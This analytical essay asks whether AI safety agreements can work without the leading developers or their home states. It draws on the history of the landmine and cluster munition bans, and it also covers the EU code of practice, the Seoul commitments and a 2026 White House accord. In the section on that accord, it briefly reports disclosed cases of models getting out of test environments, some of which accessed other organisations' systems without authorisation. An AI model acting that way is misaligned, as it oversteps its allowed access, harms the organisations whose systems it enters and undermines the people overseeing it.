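# Can AI Safety Agreements Work Without the Leading Developers Signing Them?

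## What it means for an agreement to go ahead without the leading powers or developers

Negotiators usually try to include the states whose conduct an international agreement is meant to change, but a few well-known agreements went ahead without them. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines took effect without the United States, Russia or China, which also stayed out of the International Criminal Court and the later bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Each time, a group of mostly smaller states wrote rules, accepted them and hoped to influence the powers that had refused.

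Some researchers and campaigners now want to make agreements on artificial intelligence without the leading powers or developers. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI, and the US government rejects global governance of the technology. There may never be an agreement if it depends on these companies and their government joining, but an agreement without them may not affect the conduct it is meant to govern.

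A state is a party to a treaty if the treaty legally binds it, and a non-party if not. Most non-parties matter little. Bolivia, for example, builds no frontier AI (AI at or near the highest level of capability), so its absence from an AI treaty would change little. The important absentees are holdouts, which are states or companies that refuse to join an agreement aimed at something they do.

### Consent and the veto

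Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. A government normally agrees in two steps. It first signs, which signals its intention and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, and later ratifies, which makes the treaty binding. Most treaties also have a participation threshold, the number of members they need before they take effect. The landmine ban needed forty ratifications, and once it had them, it was binding only on those forty states.

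The one partial exception is customary law, which binds even states that never signed anything. A rule can become customary law when states generally follow it out of a sense of legal duty. But a state that consistently objects while the custom is forming can avoid being bound, and powerful holdouts tend to object early and repeatedly.

A state can ignore a finished treaty it has not consented to, but whether the treaty gets finished at all depends on where the talks take place. Much arms control happens in consensus forums, where any single state can block a decision. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) describes how two of these forums stalled on landmines. One was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its members met in May 1996 to review the rules on mines and agreed only to slight technical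 adjustments. The other was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which the United States, France and Britain preferred because it also ran on consensus.

A reasonable argument for the consensus rule is that a text written without the major military powers may cover only states that never had many weapons, whereas one they have all accepted covers the weapons that exist. However, the rule also lets the least willing state determine how fast negotiations move.

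Negotiators have got around the veto in two ways. The first is to leave and start a separate process with its own rules, inviting governments that already share the aim. Canada did this in October 1996, and after meetings in Vienna, Brussels and Oslo, the landmine ban was ready for signature fourteen months later. Leaving can also divide the reluctant governments. Kamnerdrat recounts that the charity Handicap International stirred up public anger, which pushed France to drop the Conference on Disarmament and back the Canadian talks.

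The other way is a majority vote at the United Nations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. A few days later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also came out of talks in which a majority could decide. Such a vote only settles a treaty's wording, so the three states that had blocked the arms trade treaty could still refuse to join it.

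### A state that will not join and a company that will not sign

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the American delegation at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), his themes included "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Yet the United States and China were among the 86 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration on secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, and MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, noted its stress on "industry-led voluntary measures". So Washington will endorse some international texts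 on AI, but it objects to being governed by them.

A state that refuses to join a treaty is normally not bound by it. Companies cannot join treaties, but they can sign codes and pledges. If a company refuses to sign, a state with power over it can still impose the same duties by law.

The European Union has gone ahead without the full agreement of leading developers. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a ready-made way to show that they comply. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it restricts innovation, but the duties still apply to Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it must therefore show by other means that it meets the law's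 requirements on transparency and copyright. Signing changes how a company proves compliance and spares it some paperwork, but the obligation comes from the Act.

A treaty would have to reach companies the same way. The landmine ban, for instance, requires each party to back the prohibition with criminal penalties for people under its jurisdiction or control. The effect of an AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on which states have power over which developers.

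As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are headquartered in the United States, although Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London. Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX, also build large models in the United States. The nearest competitors to the American companies are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, whose best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) are some months behind. A treaty among middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers) would therefore begin without the home government of any of these companies.

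### What the developers have signed

The broadest company pledge dates from May 2024, when 16 firms agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK Government, which co-hosted the summit, called the pledge a world first and listed signatories from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including Zhipu from China. Each firm promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. More organisations joined later, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts 20 signatories, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

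The newest pledge is American. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Elsewhere the word usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

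1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
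4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all these reports and oversees the repairs.

Recent incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta prompted the clause on hacking. All three companies had disclosed cases in which their models got beyond test environments, and in four of Anthropic's cases the models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The accord creates no legal requirement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text allows only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The accord also had no penalties, and it had no dates until 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal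 team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board review by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Unlike the landmine ban, this accord has the signatures of the actors who matter most but is not law. The text is also largely their own. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). A text with that origin is unlikely to require anything the signatories would find very painful, though an outside auditor who reports to an independent board committee is a real addition if the companies give that auditor proper access. The signatories'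 allies disagree about what comes next. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

| State or company | Has joined | Has not joined |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Bletchley (2023) and New Delhi (2026) AI declarations | Paris AI statement (2025); landmine, cluster munition and nuclear bans; International Criminal Court |
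| China | Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi AI declarations | The same three weapons bans; International Criminal Court |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Seoul commitments; EU code; White House accord | None of these three |
| Meta | Seoul commitments; White House accord | EU code |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Seoul commitments; White House accord; one chapter of the EU code | The EU code's other two chapters |
| Nvidia | Seoul commitments (after the summit); White House accord | EU code |
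| Microsoft, Amazon | Seoul commitments; EU code | White House accord |
| Zhipu | Seoul commitments | EU code; White House accord |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | None of these three | EU code; White House accord; not among the first 16 in Seoul |

No company in the table refuses on principle to sign agreements. Meta turned down the European code and then drafted the American accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but not the American accord, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord. The only binding agreements in the table are the three weapons bans and the court's statute, and neither superpower is a party to any of them.

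### The dispute over whether outsiders change

The political scientist Adam Bower makes the case for going ahead in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court. Bower starts from the fact that new treaties usually build on existing rules. The laws of war already required armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid needless suffering, and the United States had long accepted both principles. Campaigners presented the landmine ban as an application of those principles to one weapon. A government that rejects such a ban can't easily claim that the subject doesn't concern it. It has to argue that its own mines are safe, necessary, or under proper control, and other governments can then hold it to what it has said. As membership grows, these excuses become more politically damaging, and the holdout starts to change its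 behavior while still refusing to sign.

How far this carries over to AI depends on whether there is accepted law to build on. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Much less law applies to training a very capable model in a private data centre, perhaps only the general duty of states not to let activities on their territory seriously harm their neighbours.

Sceptics first question how much treaties change the behaviour of their own members. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states comply so reliably because most treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so heavier punishment is needed to deter them. High compliance without enforcement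 may therefore just mean that the agreement is shallow.

States tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, which makes the treaties look more effective than they are. If 60 of 100 states have no use for a weapon, and only those 60 sign a ban on it, compliance will be perfect but the ban will have changed nothing. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined this selection effect by revisiting a study by Beth Simmons, which had found that governments accepting an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions mostly kept to it. Most of the rule's apparent effect disappeared once von Stein accounted for how those governments had differed beforehand. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied using a different method, matching signatories to similar non-signatories, and still found an effect, so the size of the correction remains in dispute.

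In *The Self-Defeating International Criminal Court* (2003), law professor Jack Goldsmith argued that a court without American backing would lack the military and political power to get hold of the people it most wanted to try.

These objections do not apply equally to Bower's claim. The selection effect concerns states that joined a treaty, while Bower's claim is about states that didn't. If a holdout changes course, a prior wish to comply is a less obvious explanation, though still a possible one, since governments stay out of treaties for many reasons. The argument about depth is a stronger objection, because a holdout's restraint may also involve little sacrifice. An army that no longer needs a weapon gives up nothing by not using it. Goldsmith's point matters most where an agreement needs active help. A landmine ban mainly needs governments to refrain from something. An AI agreement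 might also ask developers to refrain from training certain models, but checking that they had refrained would probably mean inspecting data centres, and inspectors would need someone to let them in.

### Routes to a holdout

An agreement could affect a company or state that stays out in three ways. One is stigma, disapproval strong enough to make a practice politically, commercially or reputationally damaging even where it is legal. Bower describes this route, which works through allies, investors, customers and employees.

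Members that control markets or supplies can put material pressure on a holdout by refusing to buy from it or to sell it what it needs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted its members' trade in those chemicals with states outside the treaty. In AI, the comparable assets would be access to European customers, or chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. The danger is leakage, in which the restricted activity moves to places where the rule does not apply.

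The remaining route is for members to regulate what foreigners do on their territory, which a state may do whether or not the foreigners' own government agrees. The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction on this basis over citizens of countries that haven't joined it, and the AI Act applies to American companies that do business in Europe. But a law about models on sale in Paris has little effect on a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own buildings in Texas.

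Showing that any of these worked requires evidence that a holdout behaved differently from how it would have otherwise, not just that it behaved well after an agreement took effect. Useful evidence includes the timing of the change, a comparison with similar holdouts that faced no pressure, and a record of officials or executives giving the agreement as their reason. The best evidence is a holdout giving up something it visibly wanted. Meta published a framework for managing severe AI risks in February 2025, but this was six months before the European AI Act's duties began to apply, so the framework cannot simply be attributed to them, and the promise made in Seoul is a likelier cause. If Meta delayed a model only in Europe, that would be better evidence that the European law had some force. But if the same model went on sale everywhere else on schedule, the law would have affected where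 Meta sold the model, but not how Meta built it.

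## The landmine ban and the powers that stayed out

The landmine ban is the oldest of the weapons treaties that went ahead without the leading military powers, so it has had the longest time to influence them. It covers antipersonnel mines. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobby group FCNL in Washington, defines these as mines that explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty does not ban mines that only a vehicle can set off. A farmer can set off an antipersonnel mine as easily as a soldier can, and the mine can stay dangerous for decades after a war ends.

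### The Ottawa process and the American demands

In October 1996, five months after UN weapons talks had produced only small adjustments, Canada brought about 50 governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. They expected to agree on a declaration. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had written. Some diplomats were furious, but the deadline worked because a reluctant government could no longer stall just by asking for another round of talks.

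The rules of participation also differed from those at the UN. A government that wanted a full say in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, first had to endorse a declaration in favour of a total ban. Governments that had not endorsed it could only observe. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no state had a veto. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that six charities founded in 1992, sat in on the talks. It shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

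The United States joined the process only in August 1997, and its delegation arrived in Oslo with five demands:

1. An exception for mines in Korea, where American and South Korean troops face a large North Korean army.
2. A narrower definition, so that the ban would not cover antipersonnel mines that armies scatter together with anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from clearing them.
3. A delay of up to nine years before the main prohibitions took effect.
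4. A right to leave the treaty when a member judged its supreme national interests to be at stake.
5. Stronger verification.

The other governments would not accept the exceptions. On 17 September the American delegation withdrew its proposals, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

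It is hard to say whether the negotiators should have agreed to a Korean exception. With one, the United States might have signed, and later presidents would have found it harder to reverse a treaty obligation than a predecessor's policy. But any state with a dangerous border could have asked for the same exception, and a treaty that let members keep mines wherever they expected to need them would not have banned much. Even if the United States had signed, it might not have ratified the treaty. Ratification would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which in 1999 rejected a nuclear test ban that Clinton had signed.

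The treaty text agreed in Oslo forbids parties to use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. Each party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear the mined land under its control, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The treaty has no standing inspectorate, so parties report on themselves every year, and the campaign's researchers check on all countries, including non-members, in the annual *Landmine Monitor*.

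The negotiators wrote a stricter withdrawal rule than the Americans had wanted, and it became very important almost three decades later. A party can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

### Use, production and trade

Fifteen governments used antipersonnel mines in 1998. By 2014 the number had fallen to about two, Myanmar and Syria, and neither was a party to the treaty. For years, Yemen's use of mines in 2011 was the only use by a party that researchers could confirm.

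Production also fell. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, but Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists only 12 producers, none of them party to the treaty. Of these, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now. The other eight (China, North Korea, Vietnam, Pakistan, Iran, Singapore, Cuba and Armenia) remain on the list because they have not ruled out producing mines again. Most of the states that stopped also joined the treaty, but Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without joining.

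Trade in antipersonnel mines fell furthest. At least 34 states had exported them, but in the years after the treaty researchers could confirm no transfers between states. In November 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) still listed a "virtual end to transfers" among the treaty's successes, the same week the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

| | In the 1990s | After the treaty | Recent reversal |
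|---|---|---|---|
| States using mines | 15 in 1998, some of them signatories | About two in 2014, both non-parties | Five in the 2026 survey: four non-parties and Ukraine |
| States producing mines | More than 50 | 12 on the 2025 list, all non-parties; four apparently active | Finland and Poland, both former parties, plan to produce |
| States exporting mines | At least 34 | No confirmed transfers between states | The United States, a non-party, supplied Ukraine, a party, in 2024 |

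The fall in use can be explained by wars ending, without any effect from the law. Angola signed the treaty in 1997 and went on laying mines in its civil war. It ratified in 2002, after the war was over and it had no enemy to lay mines against. In any given year, only a few governments are fighting the kind of war in which they would want mines, so the count can drop from 15 to two without many governments changing their minds.

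Counting governments also doesn't show how many mines each one lays. Only a handful of states used mines each year between 2020 and 2024, but Landmine Monitor found that yearly casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled over that period, to 1,540. Russia, which has mined Ukraine extensively since February 2022, counts as one user, the same as a government that mines a single stretch of border.

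The trade figures are the most persuasive evidence, partly because the treaty could reduce trade even if no holdout changed its position. Parties may not acquire mines, so each new member meant one fewer customer. By 2025 the treaty had closed 166 national markets, leaving Russian and Chinese manufacturers few places to export. Several non-parties, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, also announced limits on their own exports, though they can't have lost much by giving up a market that had mostly disappeared. Iran is a partial exception because it recently advertised antipersonnel mines for sale abroad.

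By 2025, 94 members had also destroyed a combined total of more than 55 million mines from their own stockpiles. Only Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in violation of the treaty, having missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010 respectively.

### American policy since 1991

The United States is the best test of whether the landmine treaty influences countries outside it, because it publishes its landmine policy and has rewritten it many times. Its main restraints began before the treaty existed. American forces last used antipersonnel mines in quantity in the 1991 Gulf War. Since then, according to an official disclosure reported by Just Security, they have used only "a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002". Congress halted exports in 1992. In May 1996, before Canada had invited anyone to Ottawa, Clinton ordered the armed forces to stop using persistent mines except in Korea and for training.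 (Persistent mines stay live until something sets them off or someone clears them, while non-persistent mines blow themselves up after a set time, with a battery that runs down if that fails.) American production stopped in 1997, the year of the Oslo talks.

After refusing to sign, Clinton set 2006 as a target for joining if the Pentagon found substitutes by then. George W. Bush dropped the target in February 2004. Under his policy, the United States would stop using persistent mines everywhere after 2010, including the anti-vehicle mines that the treaty allows, but commanders could use non-persistent mines anywhere.

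Barack Obama moved the United States back towards the treaty in 2014. In June an American delegation told the treaty's members, who were meeting in Mozambique, that the United States would no longer produce or acquire antipersonnel mines. In September the White House promised that, outside the Korean Peninsula, it would not use the mines or help anyone do what the Ottawa treaty prohibits. It also promised to start destroying stocks not required for the defence of South Korea. The treaty plainly shaped this policy, because the United States adopted its list of forbidden acts without joining.

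That rule placed only modest limits on the armed forces. They kept their mines in Korea, the one place where they had a specific plan to use them. The office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, called mines "a valuable tool in the arsenal" and noted that the new policy protected existing capabilities while the search for a substitute continued.

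In January 2020 the first Trump administration rescinded Obama's policy in a short statement, preserved in the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*. According to FCNL (2021), the new rules allowed the military to develop, produce and acquire antipersonnel mines again and to use them without geographic limits. They also moved the decision to use mines from the Pentagon's civilian leaders to regional military commanders. Joe Biden reversed this in June 2022 by restoring the ban outside Korea, and made joining the treaty the eventual aim.

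Then in November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it approved a second batch, according to the Stimson Center. American officials stressed that the mines were non-persistent and that Ukraine had promised to keep them out of populated areas. But the transfers broke a 32-year halt on exports that predated the treaty, and Biden had promised to work towards joining it. Ukraine was also a party to the treaty, which forbids its members to acquire mines.

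Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the next rules on 2 December 2025, in a memo from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Trump had already rescinded Biden's policy. Hegseth argued that mines hold up enemy forces and steer them into places where American firepower can hit them, with fewer troops and less ammunition than other methods need. Under Hegseth's interim policy:

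- There are no fixed geographic limits on using non-persistent mines.
- Regional commanders can authorise their use in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances", and inform the secretary afterwards.
- The armed forces may develop and produce new non-persistent mines, and may destroy old ones only if they are unsafe or no longer work.
- Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days of being laid and have a back-up that deactivates it.
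- Forces must still take feasible precautions for civilians, record where they lay mines, and deal with the minefields once fighting ends.

Most of the last item comes from the amended protocol on mines that the UN weapons talks agreed in May 1996. Campaigners found the protocol so weak that they left the talks to write their own text. The protocol is the main international agreement on mines that still binds the United States, so defenders of consensus forums can at least cite it in their favor.

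The 90 days Hegseth gave officials to recommend a permanent policy ended at the start of March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch was still asking what American policy was, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). FCNL still describes the December memo as the current policy. It is unclear whether Hegseth has signed a replacement.

### How much of this the treaty explains

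The export halt of 1992 and Clinton's order of May 1996 came before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them. The campaign for a ban may well have contributed to both. Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the export law, worked closely with a veterans' group that helped found the campaign. Public pressure therefore probably restrained the United States before the treaty existed. The remaining question is what the treaty added.

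A comparison with anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa treaty leaves legal, suggests that the treaty did not add much to American restraint in combat. In March 2026 American aircraft apparently scattered anti-vehicle mines over parts of Iran. Human Rights Watch cites geolocated images of mines from an air-dropped system called GATOR. The last known American use of scatterable anti-tank mines before that was in the Gulf War, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States therefore went about 35 years without scattering a legal type of mine. If a simple lack of need can explain that, it could also explain much of the restraint on antipersonnel mines over the same period. The comparison is imperfect because the dispensers often hold both types, so disapproval of antipersonnel mines might have kept the anti-tank ones in storage too. The images from Iran showed no sign of antipersonnel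 mines.

Changes in US policy fit the same cautious reading. Since 2004, Republican presidents have loosened the rules and Democratic ones have tightened them. The treaty gave Democrats a standard to move towards and their critics a way to measure how far they fell short, which probably kept some mines from being produced or used. But it didn't make the restraint hard to undo. The only restriction that has survived every president since Bush is the promise to give up persistent mines, a rule the Pentagon designed for itself.

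Members had more direct leverage where American forces stored mines on their territory. The treaty bans parties from helping anyone do what it prohibits. After Italy, Norway and Spain joined, the United States removed its antipersonnel mines from bases there. Germany, Japan and Britain decided that American mines on their soil were outside their jurisdiction or control, and let them stay. The same treaty bound all six governments, so the difference came from how hard each was willing to push an ally. Countries that host American-owned data centres would face a similar choice under an AI treaty.

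Whether the treaty changed its members' behaviour is a separate question, and selection is an obvious problem in answering it. *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (2018), by Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, Simon Hug, Livia Schubiger and Julian Wucherpfennig, examines the question in civil conflicts, where both the government and the rebels can lay mines. Rebels cannot join treaties, but a Swiss organisation called Geneva Call invites them to sign a pledge renouncing antipersonnel mines, so both sides have some way to commit themselves.

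The four researchers built a game-theoretic model of how each side decides whether to promise not to use mines and whether to keep that promise, given what the other side might do. They then compared the model with records of who had committed and who had used mines. Earlier non-use may explain why the promises appear to work, since those who were not already using mines were more willing to renounce them and continued not to use them afterwards. The study also found that the two sides' choices depended on each other, so selection is not the whole explanation. Because the study is about civil wars, its findings have limited relevance to a superpower that never made a promise. But they are a good reason not to treat the members' nearly clean record before 2022 as a measure of what the treaty achieved.

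Bower answers this kind of doubt with hard cases, states that still had a military use for mines and gave them up anyway. Two of these are Finland and Poland, which stayed out of the treaty for well over a decade because they might need mines against Russia, then joined in 2012. Finland shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and relied on mines to slow an invading army. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) notes that Finland had more than a million mines when it joined and had destroyed more than a million by August 2015.

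Selection does not easily explain Finland's decision to join. Finland wanted mines and kept them for years before destroying them, so its conduct did change. The expectations of its European partners, nearly all of them members, are a likely reason. Finland's decision is the closest the treaty's record comes to a holdout giving up something it visibly valued. But Finland joined when a Russian attack looked unlikely, so giving up mines was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been earlier or later.

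### Ukraine's suspension and five withdrawals

Ukraine was a party to the treaty when Russia, which had never joined, invaded in 2022 and began laying mines on a huge scale. The clause from Oslo keeps a party at war bound until the war ends, so Ukraine could not withdraw. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not allow suspension, and the other parties rejected the move, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Landmine Monitor had already reported growing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines, and posts on Ukrainian social media suggested that companies and individuals there were making them. No one has found a way to make Ukraine stop, and few of its allies seem eager to try.

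Five other parties could leave lawfully because they were at peace. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's soon afterwards. All five cited the threat from Russia. The Arms Control Association calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

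Finland, whose plans are the best documented, intends to buy a million mines, roughly as many as it destroyed, for €100 million, Militarnyi reports. It wants domestic production to begin by 2028, and an army engineer, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, says about six Finnish companies could make the mines. The government had signed no contracts as of October 2026. It hopes to sign them by the end of 2027 and receive the full order in the 2030s, and says it will keep the mines in warehouses in peacetime. Poland is planning on a similar or larger scale. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the two countries together intend to make millions of mines.

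The 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, published on 24 November, found new use of antipersonnel mines by four non-parties (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea) and by Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Armed groups used them in a dozen countries. Most of those countries are parties to the treaty, but a government's signature does not bind the groups fighting it. Membership fell from 166 to 162 over the year, after the five departures and Lebanon's joining.

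Mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from MAG, a British charity that clears mines. But only part of this rise reflects new mine-laying. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because people were going home to places that earlier fighting had left full of explosives. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, and both the army and its opponents are now laying mines there.

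The departures of Finland and Poland weaken Bower's argument that excuses for keeping mines become harder to sustain as membership grows. Both countries had once found those excuses too embarrassing to maintain, yet they took them up again when more than four-fifths of the world's states had joined by 2025. Membership had hardly changed since they joined, but the risk of a Russian attack, which had looked low to them then, now looked high.

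Even so, the threat from Russia does not fully explain the decisions to leave. Finland and Poland stayed in the treaty for three years after the full-scale invasion began, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has not left. The American transfers of November 2024 came a few months before the five governments announced their plans, and leaving may have been easier once the main power in NATO had supplied a party to the treaty with the banned weapon. None of the five gave this as a reason, though, so this is a guess based on timing.

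Russia shows almost no sign of restraint in how it uses mines. Pressure from allies, voters, Congress and campaigners who were free to protest shaped American policy, but the Russian government faces little such pressure from anyone it listens to. The treaty therefore influenced the United States, the holdout whose mines its members feared least. Russia, which did threaten them, could carry on as before, and some members eventually left the treaty because of that.

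An AI agreement would have this problem wherever its members gave up something they might need against a holdout. A middle power with no frontier developer loses little by promising not to train the most capable models. It would lose more by giving up AI for cyber defence or for drones while a hostile neighbour kept both, and it could later withdraw from such a promise, as Finland did from the landmine ban.

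Making a treaty harder to leave would not necessarily help. The wartime clause kept Ukraine legally bound, but mines were still used on the battlefield. The clause also gave any member with a dangerous neighbour a reason to leave early, because it could not lawfully leave once a war had begun. An AI treaty that locked members in during a crisis would give worried members the same reason to leave as soon as they saw one coming.

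## The cluster munitions ban and the companies that stopped producing

The landmine ban influenced countries outside the treaty mostly through their governments. After the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, manufacturers in the United States, Singapore, Israel and South Korea also stopped making them, though none of the four countries joined the treaty. Among the weapons treaties, these decisions are the closest parallel to a frontier AI developer changing course while its home country refuses to sign.

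A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, known as submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies developed them in the Cold War to hit airfields and large formations of tanks and troops. The bomblets land on whoever is near the target, and those that don't explode act like landmines.

### The Oslo process

*Breaking New Ground* (Docherty, 2009) is a history of the treaty by someone who lobbied for it during the negotiations. From 2001, governments and charities pressed for rules on cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that works by consensus and where talks on landmines had already stalled. In 2003 its members agreed on a fairly weak protocol covering unexploded weapons of all kinds.

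In the summer of 2006, Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last 72 hours of a five-week war, when it knew a ceasefire was coming. That November, nearly 30 states asked the forum for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. The members could agree only to keep discussing existing law, and Norway announced the same day that it would start its own process.

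Forty-six states endorsed the aim of a ban in Oslo in February 2007. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. The convention forbids parties to use, produce, transfer or stockpile cluster munitions. It took effect on 1 August 2010 and now has 112 parties. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed.

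The United States stayed away from the talks but tried to influence them. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey, more than 400 leaked State Department cables show repeated American efforts to shape the text through allies. American officials were most concerned about joint military operations and the American stockpiles that some of those allies hosted.

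### Two clauses about outsiders

Article 21 of the convention governs how parties deal with states that have not joined. Its first half obliges parties to encourage those states to join and to make their "best efforts to discourage" them from using cluster munitions. Docherty notes that no earlier weapons treaty had made this a binding duty.

The second half allows parties to fight alongside non-parties that might use cluster munitions. A party still may not use them itself, or expressly request them when it alone controls the choice of weapon. A British officer in a joint operation could therefore call for American air support without breaking the treaty, even if the American pilot then chose a cluster bomb.

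Parties disagree about the cases in between, such as guarding an ally's cluster munitions or helping to plan a strike with them. The Cluster Munition Coalition reports that at least 38 parties and signatories say the treaty's general ban on assistance still applies. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom say that Article 21 can override it. All four are close American allies, and some of them might not have joined without the clause. But the clause also gave them a reason to soften their criticism of countries that use cluster munitions. Around the treaty's second review conference, in 2020 and 2021, the same four governments and Lithuania cited Article 21 when they argued against an unequivocal condemnation of new use.

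The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain in 2010 because of the treaty, but it kept cluster shells at an army depot in Miesau, Germany, which had also joined the treaty. Those shells became important in 2023.

### The manufacturers

Textron, the maker of Bell helicopters and Cessna aircraft, was the last US producer of cluster munitions. In August 2016 it announced it would stop producing its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an air-dropped cluster bomb for use against armoured vehicles. The Pentagon had last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, so Textron depended on foreign customers. It told investors in a regulatory filing that these sales needed approval from the administration and Congress, which the political environment had made difficult to get. Three months earlier the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used the weapon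 in Yemen.

The Pentagon, Textron's main customer, stopped ordering before the Dublin text existed, so the treaty cannot explain that loss. It probably did shrink the rest of the market. The Cluster Munition Coalition names 30 countries that have received American cluster munitions. By 2016, 14 of them had joined the treaty, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada, and could no longer buy any. The remaining customers were mostly in the Middle East and Asia, and sales to them were more likely to attract attention in Congress.

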